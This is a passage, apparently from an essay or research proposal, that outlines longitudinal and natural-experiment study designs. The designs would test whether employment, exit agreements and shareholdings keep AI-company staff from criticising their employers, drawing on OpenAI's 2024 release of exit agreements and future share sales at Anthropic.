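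The other study would follow the same people over time. Researchers could collect everything that developers' staff said publicly about the companies before they joined, while they worked there and after they left. Raters who didn't know the dates would score how critical each statement was. If criticism fell when people joined and returned when they left, the job was probably keeping them quiet. If it never returned, they may have changed their minds or still have had shares and friends at the company. If there was little criticism even before they joined, selection is a better explanation. Comparing those who left with similar staff who stayed would help separate the effect of leaving from that of the month's news.

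OpenAI's release of its former staff from their exit agreements in May 2024 could help isolate the effect of money. Their friends and professional standing did not change at the same time, so a sudden rise in criticism from them, but not from former DeepMind staff, would suggest that the contracts had held them back. The scandal also gave them something new to criticize, so raters should exclude comments about the agreements themselves.

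The second date, when employees can sell their shares, is still to come, because staff at newly listed companies such as Anthropic usually have to wait some months before selling. Researchers could record now how often Anthropic's employees criticise it, then see whether those who sell become franker than those who keep their shares. People who sell may already have lost faith in the company, so researchers would need to compare each seller's statements before and after the sale. They would also have to persuade employees to reveal what they sold.
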